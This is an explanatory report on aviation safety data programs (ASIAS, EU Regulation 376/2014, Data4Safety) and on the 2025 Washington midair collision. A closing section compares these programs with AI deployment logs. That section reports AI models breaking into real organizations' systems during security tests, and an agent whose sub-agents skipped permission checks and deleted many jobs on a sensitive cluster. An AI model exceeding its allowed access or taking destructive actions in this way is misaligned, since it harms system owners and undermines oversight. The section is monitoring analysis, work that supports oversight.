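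**Matching by time and place.** Combining the data starts with the aircraft's path. A flight across the US passes through the coverage of many radar systems, and no single identifier reliably stays with it throughout. MITRE joins the pieces of radar data into a "threaded track". Its first version relied on callsigns, but two-thirds of the input data had little or no identifying information. *Threaded Track* (Eckstein, Kurcz and Silva, 2012) describes a version that needs only times and positions. Software removes faulty points, then scores how closely the positions match in pieces that overlap in time. It groups the pieces that appear to belong to one flight and fits a smooth path through them.

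The threaded track contains only surveillance data. The FAA (2020) told Congress that analysts add flight recordings, crew and controller reports, and weather data to it. They still did this by hand at the time, and the agency called the process laborious. ASIAS also had only about 500,000 reports for its 31 million flight recordings, so even if every report had concerned a different recorded flight, fewer than 2% of the recordings would have had one.

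To join two records, software has to determine that they describe the same flight, but airlines share data on the condition that analysts can't identify the flight. NASA helped solve an early version of this problem by linking airport weather to de-identified flight data. The Flight Safety Foundation described a system that encrypted data aboard the aircraft and kept any link to identities on a trusted third party's server. Encryption can help because the same flight details can produce the same code in two databases, so software can match the records without showing an analyst the details. The FAA says ASIAS encrypts and removes flight-specific information before it combines the data.

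Combining flight data with a crew report makes the flight easier to identify than either record does alone. Anyone who knows the runway and the minute of landing can probably find the flight on a public tracking website. It is therefore safest to match records using exact times and then blur the times before analysts see the result. Blurring them first protects people but prevents matching. For example, NASA's public archive of safety reports keeps only the month of each event, so an outsider would struggle to match a report to a recording (Matthews, 2025, *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

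Some ASIAS work still relies on flight recordings alone. ASIAS's *Instrument Landing System (ILS) Autopilot Coupled Approaches* (2024) examined six runways where the charts prohibit crews from letting the autopilot follow the ILS. In about 41% of the flights studied, the autopilot stayed on below 1,000 feet. The analysts could not tell whether some of these crews were flying visually with the ILS as a backup, so they planned to check radio recordings. More detailed flight recordings would also help. Standard quick access recorders sample ILS signals too coarsely to judge their quality, so China Southern uses recorders that take eight readings a second, according to ICAO's *Research on Operational Quality Analysis of ILS By Airborne DAR Data*.

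### Reading reports with software

Analysts need software to find the reports about a particular problem among hundreds of thousands. Older programs learn from reports that people have already sorted. Researchers can instead give a language model a report's narrative and a list of categories and ask it to choose among them.

Models answer simple questions best. *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a road crash in Kentucky had resulted from an earlier one. A large Llama model was right 93% of the time and a small one 85%. In *Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Models to Classify Phase of Flight* (2025), older neural networks chose among seven phases of flight with over 68% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing.

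Identifying causes is harder. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) trained a small Llama model to label the human factors in accident reports. Its labels matched the reference labels exactly in 18% of cases and at least partly in 88%.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis* (2025) shows why the share of reports with an identified cause is a poor measure of success. Language models identified at least one cause for nearly all of 19,161 near misses at sea, whereas experts alone had identified causes for about 2%. But in a test on records that experts had labeled, one model given no added context matched at least one of the experts' causes only 46% to 53% of the time.

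Models also have trouble judging urgency. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026), models classified traffic situations as normal, warning or hazard. They easily recognized clear hazards but made errors when judging how imminent a danger was.

Some of a model's apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) reports that three reviewers of aviation narratives had agreement scores of about 0.46 to 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A better model can't fully overcome this, because its score depends on whose labels the researchers treat as correct.

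Several of these studies used small or older models, and the best current ones would probably do better. But airlines don't allow confidential ASAP reports to leave the company, so they can only use models they can run themselves. Matthews ran a small Llama model this way, on local hardware, to search 254,126 public narratives for good responses to problems. The model found 146,517 examples of people responding to a situation but only 244 of people anticipating one. Pilots anticipate problems all the time, so either they seldom write about it or the model missed most of the examples.

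Even an accurate model can give a badly wrong count of a rare event. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports concern unset flaps, and a model classifies 93% of reports correctly, whether or not they concern flaps. It will find 93 of the 100, but it will also wrongly flag 693 others. Its total of 786 is nearly eight times the true number. The model is still useful if an analyst reads those 786 reports instead of all 10,000, but the airline shouldn't put the raw total on a trend chart.

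### Why report counts are not event rates

Even a perfect count of reports would not be a count of events. The number of reports depends on how much the airline flies, how often the event happens and how often crews report it:

$$\text{reports} = \text{flights} \times \text{events per flight} \times \text{share reported}$$

Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights a year and has 400 events of one kind. Crews report 10% of them, so the airline receives 40 reports. The next year, better training halves the events to 200, but greater trust raises the share reported to 30%. The airline now receives 60 reports, a 50% increase, although its crews are flying more safely.

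The share of events that crews report also differs between hazards, because crews can't report what they don't notice, so the airline can't rank hazards by the number of reports. A similar gap between reports and measured encounters existed near Washington before the January 2025 collision.

If the airline can match crew reports to flight recordings, it can estimate how many events each source misses. Suppose flight data monitoring finds 90 events, crews report 40, and 30 appear in both. Flight data monitoring detected 30 of the 40 reported events, or 75%. If it detected the same share of all events, there were about 120 in total. The two sources together found 100 different events, so about 20 appear in neither.

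This estimate assumes that an event's chance of being in one source doesn't depend on whether it is in the other. But severe events are more likely both to trigger the software and to prompt a report, so the overlap is larger than it would be by chance, and the true number of missed events is probably higher than 20.

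## Reporting and data sharing in Europe

US airlines and their employees take part in most of these programs by choice. European Union law requires pilots and many other aviation workers to report certain events, and requires their employers to analyze the reports. It also requires airlines that fly large aircraft to monitor flight data, but they can choose whether to pool that data.

### Who must report, and by when

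The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) has set the reporting rules since November 15, 2015. It covers "occurrences", which are safety-related events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could if left uncorrected. These include both accidents and precursors.

People must report an occurrence if it may pose a significant risk and belongs to a listed category, such as near collisions, fuel problems or structural defects. The duty applies to captains, air traffic controllers, airport safety staff, and people who design, build, maintain or load aircraft.

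If a loading vehicle strikes a parked airliner at noon on March 2, the driver has 72 hours, until noon on March 5, to tell the employer, barring exceptional circumstances. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national aviation authority, or the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, if EASA certified the company, so the authority might not hear about the collision until March 8.

The company must look for the underlying hazard, correct it and check that the correction works. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the report. The final results are normally due within three months. If the authority considers the response inadequate, it must make sure the company does more. An ASAP committee in the US has no such power, because a company can decline its recommendations.

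Every company must also have a voluntary channel for other safety concerns, such as a chart that a pilot finds confusing, and must pass on any report that may involve a safety risk.

The list of reportable events changes as aviation changes. A July 2026 amendment added accidental information security failures, such as malware infections, and events involving higher-risk drones, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1821* (2026).

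### The central repository and its risk scores

National authorities store the reports without names and copy them to the European Central Repository within 30 days. Aviation regulators and accident investigators across the EU can search it directly. Airlines, manufacturers and researchers must apply for information and normally receive only combined or anonymized data about other companies. Applicants had made 86 requests by the end of 2019, and the authorities had refused six, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020).

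Unlike ASIAS, the repository is not meant for benchmarking. Under the previous law, some countries withheld data because they feared others would use it to compare safety records for commercial purposes. The restriction may have encouraged countries to share, but airlines can't use the repository to find out whether their problems are unusual.

EASA combines the repository with other sources, including accident investigations and its own inspections, to set priorities for a Europe-wide safety plan. A problem qualifies only if it affects more than one type of product, organization, authority or country, as Poralla (2026) explains in *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting*.

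Since January 1, 2023, authorities have had to use a common risk classification scheme to help set priorities. An analyst decides what kind of accident an event could have led to, then scores how severe that accident might have been and how likely it was. A near miss between two full airliners can therefore score high even though nobody was hurt.

Only 46% of records from 2023 and 2024 had a usable score, according to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025*. About 87,000 others were marked only "pending", which seems to happen in just one country. Only 28% of records had both a score entry and the type of accident the event could have caused.

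Some of the recorded scores are doubtful. About one in five scored accidents and serious incidents had a low-risk rating, which EASA had not expected. It noted that 2023 was the scheme's first year and that completion improved in 2024. For now, a ranking of risks based on these scores could reflect which countries fill in the form as much as where the danger is.

### Protection for people who report

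Under the regulation, employers may not penalize workers for what someone reported. Authorities may not use a report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions. Countries also may not take action over unintentional violations that they learn about only from a report, unless their criminal law provides otherwise.

The protection does not cover willful misconduct. It also excludes cases where someone severely disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional duty, causing foreseeable damage or seriously compromising safety. The regulation does not define willful misconduct, so a mechanic who knowingly skips a step to save time can't be sure of protection. Anyone who deliberately fails to file a required report can also lose protection and face a penalty.

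Protection remains incomplete in national courts, as it does in the US. Accident victims can still sue, and prosecutors can still apply national criminal law. The regulation calls for aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance justice with the continued supply of safety information. Only seven countries had any such arrangement, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021).

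Each country must also designate a body to which workers can complain if an employer breaks the rules. In 2020 the Commission identified 11 countries that had failed to do so and opened infringement cases. Where such a body existed, workers may not have known about it. At an industry workshop, only four of 31 participants said they knew of one in their country. A pilot's protection in practice therefore depended heavily on where the airline was based, despite the common European law.

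The European Commission found that even when names were removed, readers could sometimes use the circumstances to work out who was involved, especially at small companies.

The limits on how authorities may use reports also stop aviation authorities from passing safety reports to security authorities, so people have to report some fires and laser attacks twice.

### Compulsory flight data monitoring

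A separate EU rule, ORO.AOC.130, requires airlines to monitor flight data from airplanes with a maximum takeoff weight above 27,000 kilograms, the same threshold as ICAO's standard. The monitoring program must be non-punitive and protect the sources of the data.

The accompanying guidance calls for a document signed by management and crew representatives. The document sets out who may see the data, how long the airline keeps them, how it contacts crews for an explanation, and when it may lift confidentiality, for example in a case of gross negligence. European airlines therefore still have to negotiate much of what a US airline and its union put in their agreement, but neither side can stop the monitoring by withdrawing.

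The weight limit leaves out some common airliners. An ATR 72 turboprop weighs at most about 23,000 kilograms, so an airline could fly only ATRs and have no legal duty to monitor them. The small turboprops missing from ASIAS's flight recordings in 2013, such as the Saab 340, would also fall below the limit. The Colgan Air turboprop that crashed in 2009 was a Dash 8-400, which has a maximum weight of about 29,000 kilograms, so a European airline flying the same aircraft today would need a program.

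In the US, FOQA is voluntary, and airlines that join receive protection from enforcement as an incentive. European regulators don't need to offer an incentive because they require airlines to monitor flight data. The requirement ensures that a program exists, but not that the airline runs it well. An airline could meet the basic requirement with poorly chosen limits and little follow-up.

Europe therefore also relies on voluntary cooperation to improve the programs. EOFDM, the forum that produced the guidance on event definitions, works with EASA to help airlines get more safety benefit from monitoring, according to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)*.

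### Data4Safety

Data4Safety is the closest European equivalent of ASIAS. EASA began a feasibility study in 2015 and a proof of concept in 2017. *Data4Safety*, an early EASA description of the program, gave 2020 as the date for the operational phase, but EASA later moved it to 2026.

Some of the delay probably came from rebuilding the technology. The program started with a custom platform, then switched to off-the-shelf tools and a new provider. According to *DATA4SAFETY*, the program spent a year preparing the tender, with input from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. The new platforms entered service in mid-2024. By June 2026, EASA was listing the program's directed studies among its sources of safety information.

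The development phase began in 2022 with 12 founding members: six aircraft operators, three national authorities, two manufacturers and the European Cockpit Association. Eight airlines, eight air traffic service providers and the international controllers' federation joined in October 2023. EASA's *First D4S General assembly* says 12 national authorities also joined then, whereas *Government-Industry Data and Information Sharing Programmes* says 15. The higher figure may include the three founding authorities. Nine more countries and eight airports joined in September 2024.

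These figures add up to 14 aircraft operators, compared with 45 airlines in ASIAS. The EU had 623 certified commercial operators in 2024. Data4Safety's share of flights could be much larger than its share of operators, as it is for ASIAS, because big airlines operate far more flights.

The program encrypts data in transit and keeps it in dedicated storage in Frankfurt, where it is subject to German and EU law. Its safeguards also include a "rule of three", according to EASA's *D4S COSCAP SEA Introduction Briefing Data4Safety*. This presumably requires each chart to combine data from at least three organizations, so that no member can work out another's figures by subtracting its own.

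| | ASIAS | Data4Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | MITRE, a non-profit company outside the FAA | A program run by EASA, with storage in Frankfurt |
| Who oversees studies | A joint government and industry board until 2024, joint working groups since | A steering board, a technical board and a supervisory panel; members also review studies at a general assembly |
| What the public can see | Selected findings, with most other material exempt from records requests | Selected results, such as criteria for detecting unstable approaches |

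The biggest difference from the US program is that a regulator, EASA, runs Data4Safety. US airlines joined their program partly because their regulator would not hold the data. EASA writes technical rules, certifies some companies and inspects national authorities, so Data4Safety's members have to rely more on the program's internal rules to keep their data away from enforcement staff. Giving pilots and airlines a role in governing the program should help, but contractual protections are easier to change than an arrangement in which a separate organization holds the data.

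Data4Safety's published analyses include guidance on detecting unstable approaches, with criteria that any airline can use, member or not. The guidance shows that the program can improve how airlines measure a known problem, but not that it can discover a new hazard, as ASIAS did with the false terrain warnings.

### Whether the regulation has worked

The number of reports the repository received each year grew from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. Air passenger numbers grew by 26% from 2014 to 2018, too little to explain the roughly 45% increase in reports. Researchers working for the Commission also forecast how reporting would have grown without the regulation, and the actual numbers were higher. The total has since reached roughly 340,000 a year, judging by EASA's figures for 2023 and 2024.

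It is less clear why people report more. EASA treats the number of reports as an indicator of changes in safety culture, but where reporting is mandatory, the number can also rise because companies fear penalties or have just set up a reporting system, as some ground handling companies had. Counting mandatory and voluntary reports separately would help show whether people report out of trust or obligation, but the Commission found that most countries' databases did not distinguish between them.

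Analysis improved less than collection. National authorities told the evaluators that processing reports left them little time to study the contents. Of 25 industry representatives at a workshop, 23 said it was unclear what happened to reports after they sent them in. Without that feedback, people have less reason to write their next report carefully. Fewer than half of the workshop participants had taken corrective action because of their analysis, although almost all used it in other ways, such as for training.

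The evidence that the regulation reduced accidents is weak. In the Commission's analysis, the accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards, whereas it was forecast to stay flat without the regulation. However, EASA's figures show the rate falling continuously from 2014, the year before the regulation applied, and other safety measures were also in place. According to the evaluation, no firm conclusions can be drawn, yet the regulation contributed "to some extent". That is plausible, since more reports should help authorities find hazards, but the data can't isolate the regulation's effect.

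The financial case is similarly uncertain. The evaluation estimated that benefits were 1.14 times costs and described this as "considerably more benefits than costs". If it overstated the benefits by 14%, they would only have equaled the costs. Few companies answered the questionnaire about costs, so an error of that size would not be surprising.

### Arguments for and against compulsion

A reporting program is harder to abandon when the law requires it. When American Airlines and its pilots' union had a dispute in 2008, their reporting program lapsed. A European airline in the same position would still have to collect and analyze reports. The legal requirement also brings in companies that might never have volunteered, and an authority can insist on a remedy that costs the company money.

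The main objection to a legal duty to report is that it is hard to enforce when only one person knows what happened. If a captain mishears an altitude and no controller or colleague notices, the authority can't punish the captain for staying silent. Reporting therefore depends on the captain believing it is safe, in Europe as in the US. A worried employee can also satisfy the law with a short account that leaves out fatigue or a deliberate shortcut.

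Compulsory reporting also depends on competent national authorities. EASA's 2024 inspections found that authorities were losing qualified staff to better-paid jobs in the industry, and that newly trained inspectors sometimes carried out only superficial checks. An authority with too few analysts could collect more reports every year but learn little from them.

These objections are weaker for flight data, because recording a flight does not depend on anyone's candor. The European rule still needs its non-punitive provisions because the crew must be candid when asked to explain an event.

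US airlines' ASAPs were receiving over 100,000 reports a year by 2018, far fewer than the European repository. But the European total includes reports from airports, manufacturers and air traffic controllers, so comparing totals would not show which approach gets more events reported. A fairer test would take events that flight data can detect independently, such as terrain warnings, and compare the share that crews reported at similar European and US airlines. Even this would mix the effect of the law with differences in how much crews trust their employers, so researchers would need to include many airlines and ask crews about trust.

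## The January 2025 Washington collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. The jet had been approaching runway 1 until a controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which took it across Route 4, a helicopter route along the river's east bank. The helicopter crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight, but they were probably looking at a different aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter over the east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33, and even closer if it strayed toward the middle of the river. The two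 aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

PSA had a crew reporting program, monitored its flight data and belonged to ASIAS. The FAA had years of radar records from the area. These sources contained plenty of evidence that helicopters and airliners were coming close to each other, and the tower's controllers had asked the FAA to move the helicopter route.

### Signals before the collision

The NTSB gathered these figures after the collision:

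| Source | What it counts | Period | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP reports | Pilots' reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 a year |
| Ground receivers | Resolution advisories within 10 nautical miles of the airport, whatever the other aircraft was | Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | 366 | 15 a month |
| Radar, wide limits | Commercial airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 a month |
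| Radar, narrow limits | The same, within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 a month |
| Radar, two helicopter routes | Airplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 | 5.6 a month |

The radar count and the count of pilots' reports are both 85 by coincidence. Investigators received the radar count from ASIAS in the first weeks after the collision, so early mentions of 85 close calls probably refer to the radar count, not the pilots' reports.

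The average of 5.6 encounters a month in the last row does not fit its period. January 2018 through February 2025 is 86 months, over which 348 encounters would average 4.0 a month. An average of 5.6 implies 62 months, as do the report's figures for encounters within 1,000 feet on the same routes (4,067 in total, 65.6 a month). Leaving out two full years would explain the 24-month difference. The analysts may have excluded pandemic years, since figures on runway use from the same radar system skip 2020 to 2022, but this is a guess. With either average, helicopters on these two routes came within 500 feet of airliners about once a week.

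Most of the encounters in the table were not near-collisions. The 390 a month amount to 1.6% of commercial flights at the airport. Many were probably legal, because controllers often let a helicopter pilot keep clear of an airplane by watching it, a practice called visual separation. Radar data do not show when controllers did this.

The figure of 15 resolution advisories a month also overstates the problem with helicopters, because some of the advisories involved other kinds of aircraft. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 cases, and 56 of those were helicopters, nearly all belonging to police or medical operators. Airlines' flight recordings show 78 advisories caused by helicopters from 2021 through 2024, or fewer than two a month.

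The closest encounters, those within the narrow radar limits, are harder to dismiss. They occurred on about one flight in 11,000, and the airplane was arriving in every case.

Pilots reported far fewer close calls with helicopters than radar detected. They filed about 1.5 ASAP reports a month, while radar showed several encounters a month within 500 feet on just two routes. Some crews may never have seen the helicopter, and others may have thought the distance was normal.

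The reports they did file were informative. After the collision, the FAA used an AI model to categorize reports, and the summary noted evasive maneuvers on approaches to runway 33. In one report in NASA's public archive, a pilot landing on runway 33 described a helicopter crew who confirmed that they could see the airplane, then seemed to turn directly into its path. In another, from April 2024, a pilot who had flown about 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from controllers asked for better separation along the river.

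### Where the warnings stopped

**ASIAS did not actively monitor the most useful data it had access to**, which were the radar-based proximity data and the advisories picked up by ground receivers. It had found some risk near bridges upriver and downriver of the airport from resolution advisories in airlines' flight recordings. Resolution advisories could not reveal risk close to the runway, because the collision avoidance system does not issue them to an aircraft descending below 900 feet. At lower heights it can still give a traffic advisory, which points out another aircraft without telling the crew what to do. The jet's crew received one about 20 seconds before the collision. But about half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save traffic advisories for flight data monitoring.

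The airport looked fairly safe on the measure that analysts could see. It had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. The FAA and ASIAS also combined all of an airport's traffic when they assessed collision risk, so a danger specific to helicopters did not stand out. The airline whose Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol had made a similar mistake by comparing airports but not runways.

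**PSA could not see the radar-based data.** The airline reviewed its crews' reports and its own recordings, and checked the ASIAS dashboards monthly, though their data were three to six months old. Its manual required pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories, so a crew could have a close encounter below 900 feet without having to report it. PSA was already paying attention to the airport because of runway incursions and mistakes on the ground, but neither it nor the pilots' and controllers' unions had identified a heightened risk of colliding with a helicopter.

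The Army had almost no data of its own. It did not take part in ASIAS or monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety. Defense Department policy required such monitoring, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it. The Army's near-miss system contained 24 reports from October 2019 through February 2025, none from near the airport.

Flight data monitoring would probably have exposed a serious problem with helicopter altitudes. From January 2024 through January 2025, radar tracked 523 helicopter flights along the part of Route 4 where the collision happened, and 260 of them exceeded the maximum altitude at some point. Those flights included civilian helicopters, but the military made about 79% of helicopter flights on the area's routes.

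The altimeters were part of the cause. Several small errors, each within the permitted tolerance, could add up to more than 100 feet. A crew could therefore read 200 feet while flying at 300. The NTSB concluded that the accident crew's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so they thought they were below the limit.

An engineer could have identified the flaw and rejected the route without any data on close calls. The route left 75 feet between the aircraft if everyone flew perfectly along the east bank, and altimeter error alone could eliminate that gap. Army and FAA standards also allowed pilots to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude.

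**FAA reviewers classed none of 874 automated alerts as near midair collisions.** The FAA's ARIA software scores encounters by how close two aircraft are, how close they are about to get and how quickly they are converging. It sends the riskiest to a quality assurance team. The software flagged the 874 encounters around the airport from June 2022 through May 2025. That period runs four months past the accident, but most of the alerts must have come before it.

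The FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which aircraft could have collided because they came within 500 feet, or one that a pilot reports as a collision hazard. Reviewers must therefore judge whether a collision was possible. They mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally search for voluntary reports. Visual separation is legal, so a dangerous encounter could easily pass this review.

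Any one of the 874 decisions might have been right, but when a team rejects every alert for almost three years, either the software is very poor or the team is looking for the wrong thing. Managers could have found out which by having someone else recheck a sample. The FAA introduced a more thorough way to analyze such encounters in 2022, but withdrew it for revision after three months and had not adopted it nationwide by the time of the NTSB's report.

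**The FAA turned down the controllers' proposals.** A military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013. Tower controllers formed a working group in response and proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 beside the airport. They repeated the suggestion in later years. Members recalled that senior management did not explain why the FAA did not adopt it.

The group also wanted to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, and the tower had identified one where the 2025 collision later happened. The FAA refused because it used the term for places on the ground, such as taxiways, and the chart's specification did not include hotspots. The agency's rules required it to review helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had done so at this airport.

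The working group was informal, so apparently nobody had to respond to it. When an airline rejects an ASAP committee's recommendation, the program's manager must record the reason. A similar rule would not have forced the FAA to move the route, but it would have given the controllers a written refusal to challenge.

### Whether confidentiality hid the risk

The NTSB explained the failure in two different ways. In Finding 63, it said that several data sources contained evidence of the risk, but limited access to the data and limited use of them made it harder for government and industry to recognize it. In Finding 66, it said that the FAA's air traffic branch had many opportunities to identify the risk, and was even "made aware of" it, but failed to recognize and reduce it.

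Some evidence supports the view that confidential sharing hid the danger. Only organizations that contribute to ASIAS can use its confidential data, and the helicopter operators around Washington mostly could not see how often their aircraft alarmed airline crews. Even the NTSB received only summaries of the confidential reports, under an agreement that also lets ASIAS decide what the NTSB may publish. If the radar counts had been public, a local politician or journalist could have asked the FAA why airliners and helicopters were passing so close together.

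But the best evidence came from radar records, which the FAA controlled, rather than from airlines' confidential data. Some pilots' reports were in a public archive, and anyone could buy tracking data from aircraft that broadcast their positions, although the accident helicopter was not doing so. Confidentiality therefore kept part of the evidence from people who might have pressured the FAA, but not from the FAA itself, which had the power to move the route. Making ASAP reports public would also have been a poor remedy, since many of the 85 pilots might not have reported anything without protection.

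The other, much more convincing explanation is that the data were good enough and management failed. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the FAA's failure to review its routes and available data and to act on recommendations. A former quality control specialist at the tower said managers had often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Other controllers said they were comfortable reporting problems. Whichever account is more typical, the controllers had clearly told the FAA about the route.

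Still, the data had weaknesses. Aircraft received no resolution advisories at the altitude where this collision happened, the Army recorded nothing useful, and nobody had agreed on how close was too close. An official could call 390 encounters a month routine, or cite the low rate of resolution advisories as evidence that the airport was safe. The controllers were arguing from experience against an arrangement that had not yet killed anyone. A count of encounters within 500 feet, and a limit the FAA had set in advance, might have helped them win the argument.

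According to Finding 67, the FAA's air traffic branch also did not coordinate its safety work effectively with outside organizations. For example, the airport had an active local safety council, but FAA rules did not require it to include airlines or helicopter operators. So the people who could have compared the jet's approach path with the helicopter's altimeter errors had no regular reason to meet.

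### The FAA's account and the limits of hindsight

At the NTSB's hearing, a senior official in the FAA's air traffic branch said its analyses had not identified the airport as an outlier for collision risk. He acknowledged that the analyses had missed the dangers of the airport's complex airspace, including how heavily controllers relied on visual separation. FAA chart specialists explained that helicopter routes were recommended paths, which the agency had not designed to keep helicopters away from airplanes. But three pilots from the Army battalion involved had believed that staying below the published altitude kept them clear of airliners.

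The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. On March 14, 2025, it removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts, which went further than the NTSB had asked. It also used proximity data to look for conflicts on helicopter routes at other airports, and in December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency. The NTSB complained that the FAA had repeatedly withheld information the NTSB requested or given incomplete answers, so there may be more to learn about why the FAA rejected the controllers' proposals.

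Warnings are easier to find after an accident, and investigators already knew the airport, the route and the runway. An analyst in 2024 would have had 16,116 ASAP reports related to this airport from the previous few years, of which about one in 190 described a close call with a helicopter. Controllers had filed another 172,518 mandatory reports since 2013, and only 90 were about such events. When aircraft were landing toward the north, only about 7% of arrivals used runway 33. The analyst would also have had other hazards to worry about, including the runway incursions that concerned PSA.

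Counts from Washington alone also do not show that the airport would have stood out among other airports. The FAA could test this by applying the same distance limits to radar data from before 2025 at every airport with charted helicopter routes. If Washington ranked near the top, routine monitoring would probably have caught the problem. If it ranked in the middle, the FAA would have needed to examine the routes themselves, and several other airports may need attention now.

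Ignoring the controllers is harder to excuse on the grounds of hindsight, because they had singled out this part of the route years earlier, after an event much like the collision that killed 67 people. If it had been removed, police and medical helicopters would have needed another way past the airport. But the FAA could have limited the closure to times when airplanes were using runway 33, which is essentially what the NTSB urgently recommended in March 2025. Few flights landed on that runway, so the disruption should have been modest.

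### Defining close encounters and telling those involved

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in its final report, two of which deal directly with proximity data. They are Recommendations 30 and 31 in the version that NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress (Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*), and A-26-37 and A-26-38 in the published report.

Under Recommendation 30, the FAA would define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen. The reason, given in Finding 64, is that wider access to standardized information would make it more likely that someone detects a hazard before an accident. Radar data for Washington show 15,214, 210 or 85 encounters over the same 39 months, depending on the distances used to define one. Until everyone uses the same limits, nobody can compare airports or tell whether one is getting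 worse.

Distance alone would be a crude definition, since two aircraft flying side by side are in less danger than two heading toward each other. ARIA already accounts for this by measuring how fast aircraft are converging. The FAA could publish such a measure along with counts at several distances, so the result does not depend on a single cutoff. The radar data belong to the government, so publishing the database would not break any promise to airlines. The database should leave out exact times to protect the crews' identities.

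A public database would make a problem harder to ignore, but it wouldn't require anyone to fix it. The FAA should also set the rate of encounters that triggers a review of a route, and name an official who must publish the outcome.

Under Recommendation 31, the FAA would promptly notify everyone involved in a near midair collision or a resolution advisory. According to Finding 65, the agency had no established process for this. The pilot of a helicopter without a collision avoidance system may never find out that it triggered an advisory in an airliner. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been causing advisories near the airport. The analysts who examined the 366 advisories found that the other aircraft becomes harder to identify as time passes, so prompt notification matters.

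This is probably the easier recommendation to carry out, because the FAA already defines both events. But on its own it would miss many encounters like the one in January 2025. Below 900 feet there is usually no resolution advisory to trigger a notice, and FAA reviewers had not been classifying any of ARIA's alerts as near midair collisions. The notices would also need to cover close encounters under the new definition.

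On July 27, 2026, six months after the NTSB adopted its report, chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" behind the collision. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) credited Congress with important steps but noted that it had left for its August recess without acting on a final bill. She urged lawmakers to settle their differences in time to vote in September. She did not say what progress the FAA had made on either data recommendation.

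## Defining warning events in AI deployment logs

After the Washington collision, the NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, because there was no agreed threshold for how close was too close. AI developers face the same task with their deployment logs. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools such as a web browser or a command line, can delete the wrong files or enter a system unrelated to its task, often without lasting harm. Someone has to define what these near misses look like in a log before software can count them.

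### What a log holds

| Part of the log | What an analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | What the user, and the company running the product, asked for |
| Outputs, including any written reasoning | What the agent told the user and how it explained its choices |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did |
| Permissions | What the agent was free to do, and which requests the system refused |
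| Errors | Where the agent got stuck, often just before it tried something unusual |
| Model version and settings | Which system acted |

Flight recordings omit controllers' instructions, so an analyst can't easily tell an instructed runway change from a mistake. An AI log usually includes the instructions given to the agent, which makes it better evidence of whether the agent followed them.

An AI log is worse evidence of outcomes than a flight recording, which shows how the landing ended. The log may stop when the agent sends a file or changes a database. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*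 (2026). To learn what happened after an agent's last action, a developer has to check other records, such as backups, complaints and later changes to the same code.

### Traffic missing from the log

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. This affected about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

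Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could later run another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Airlines that store routine measurements can recheck old flights in the same way.

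In another case, Anthropic was not logging an employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent launched sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), says the company discovered these agents only because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

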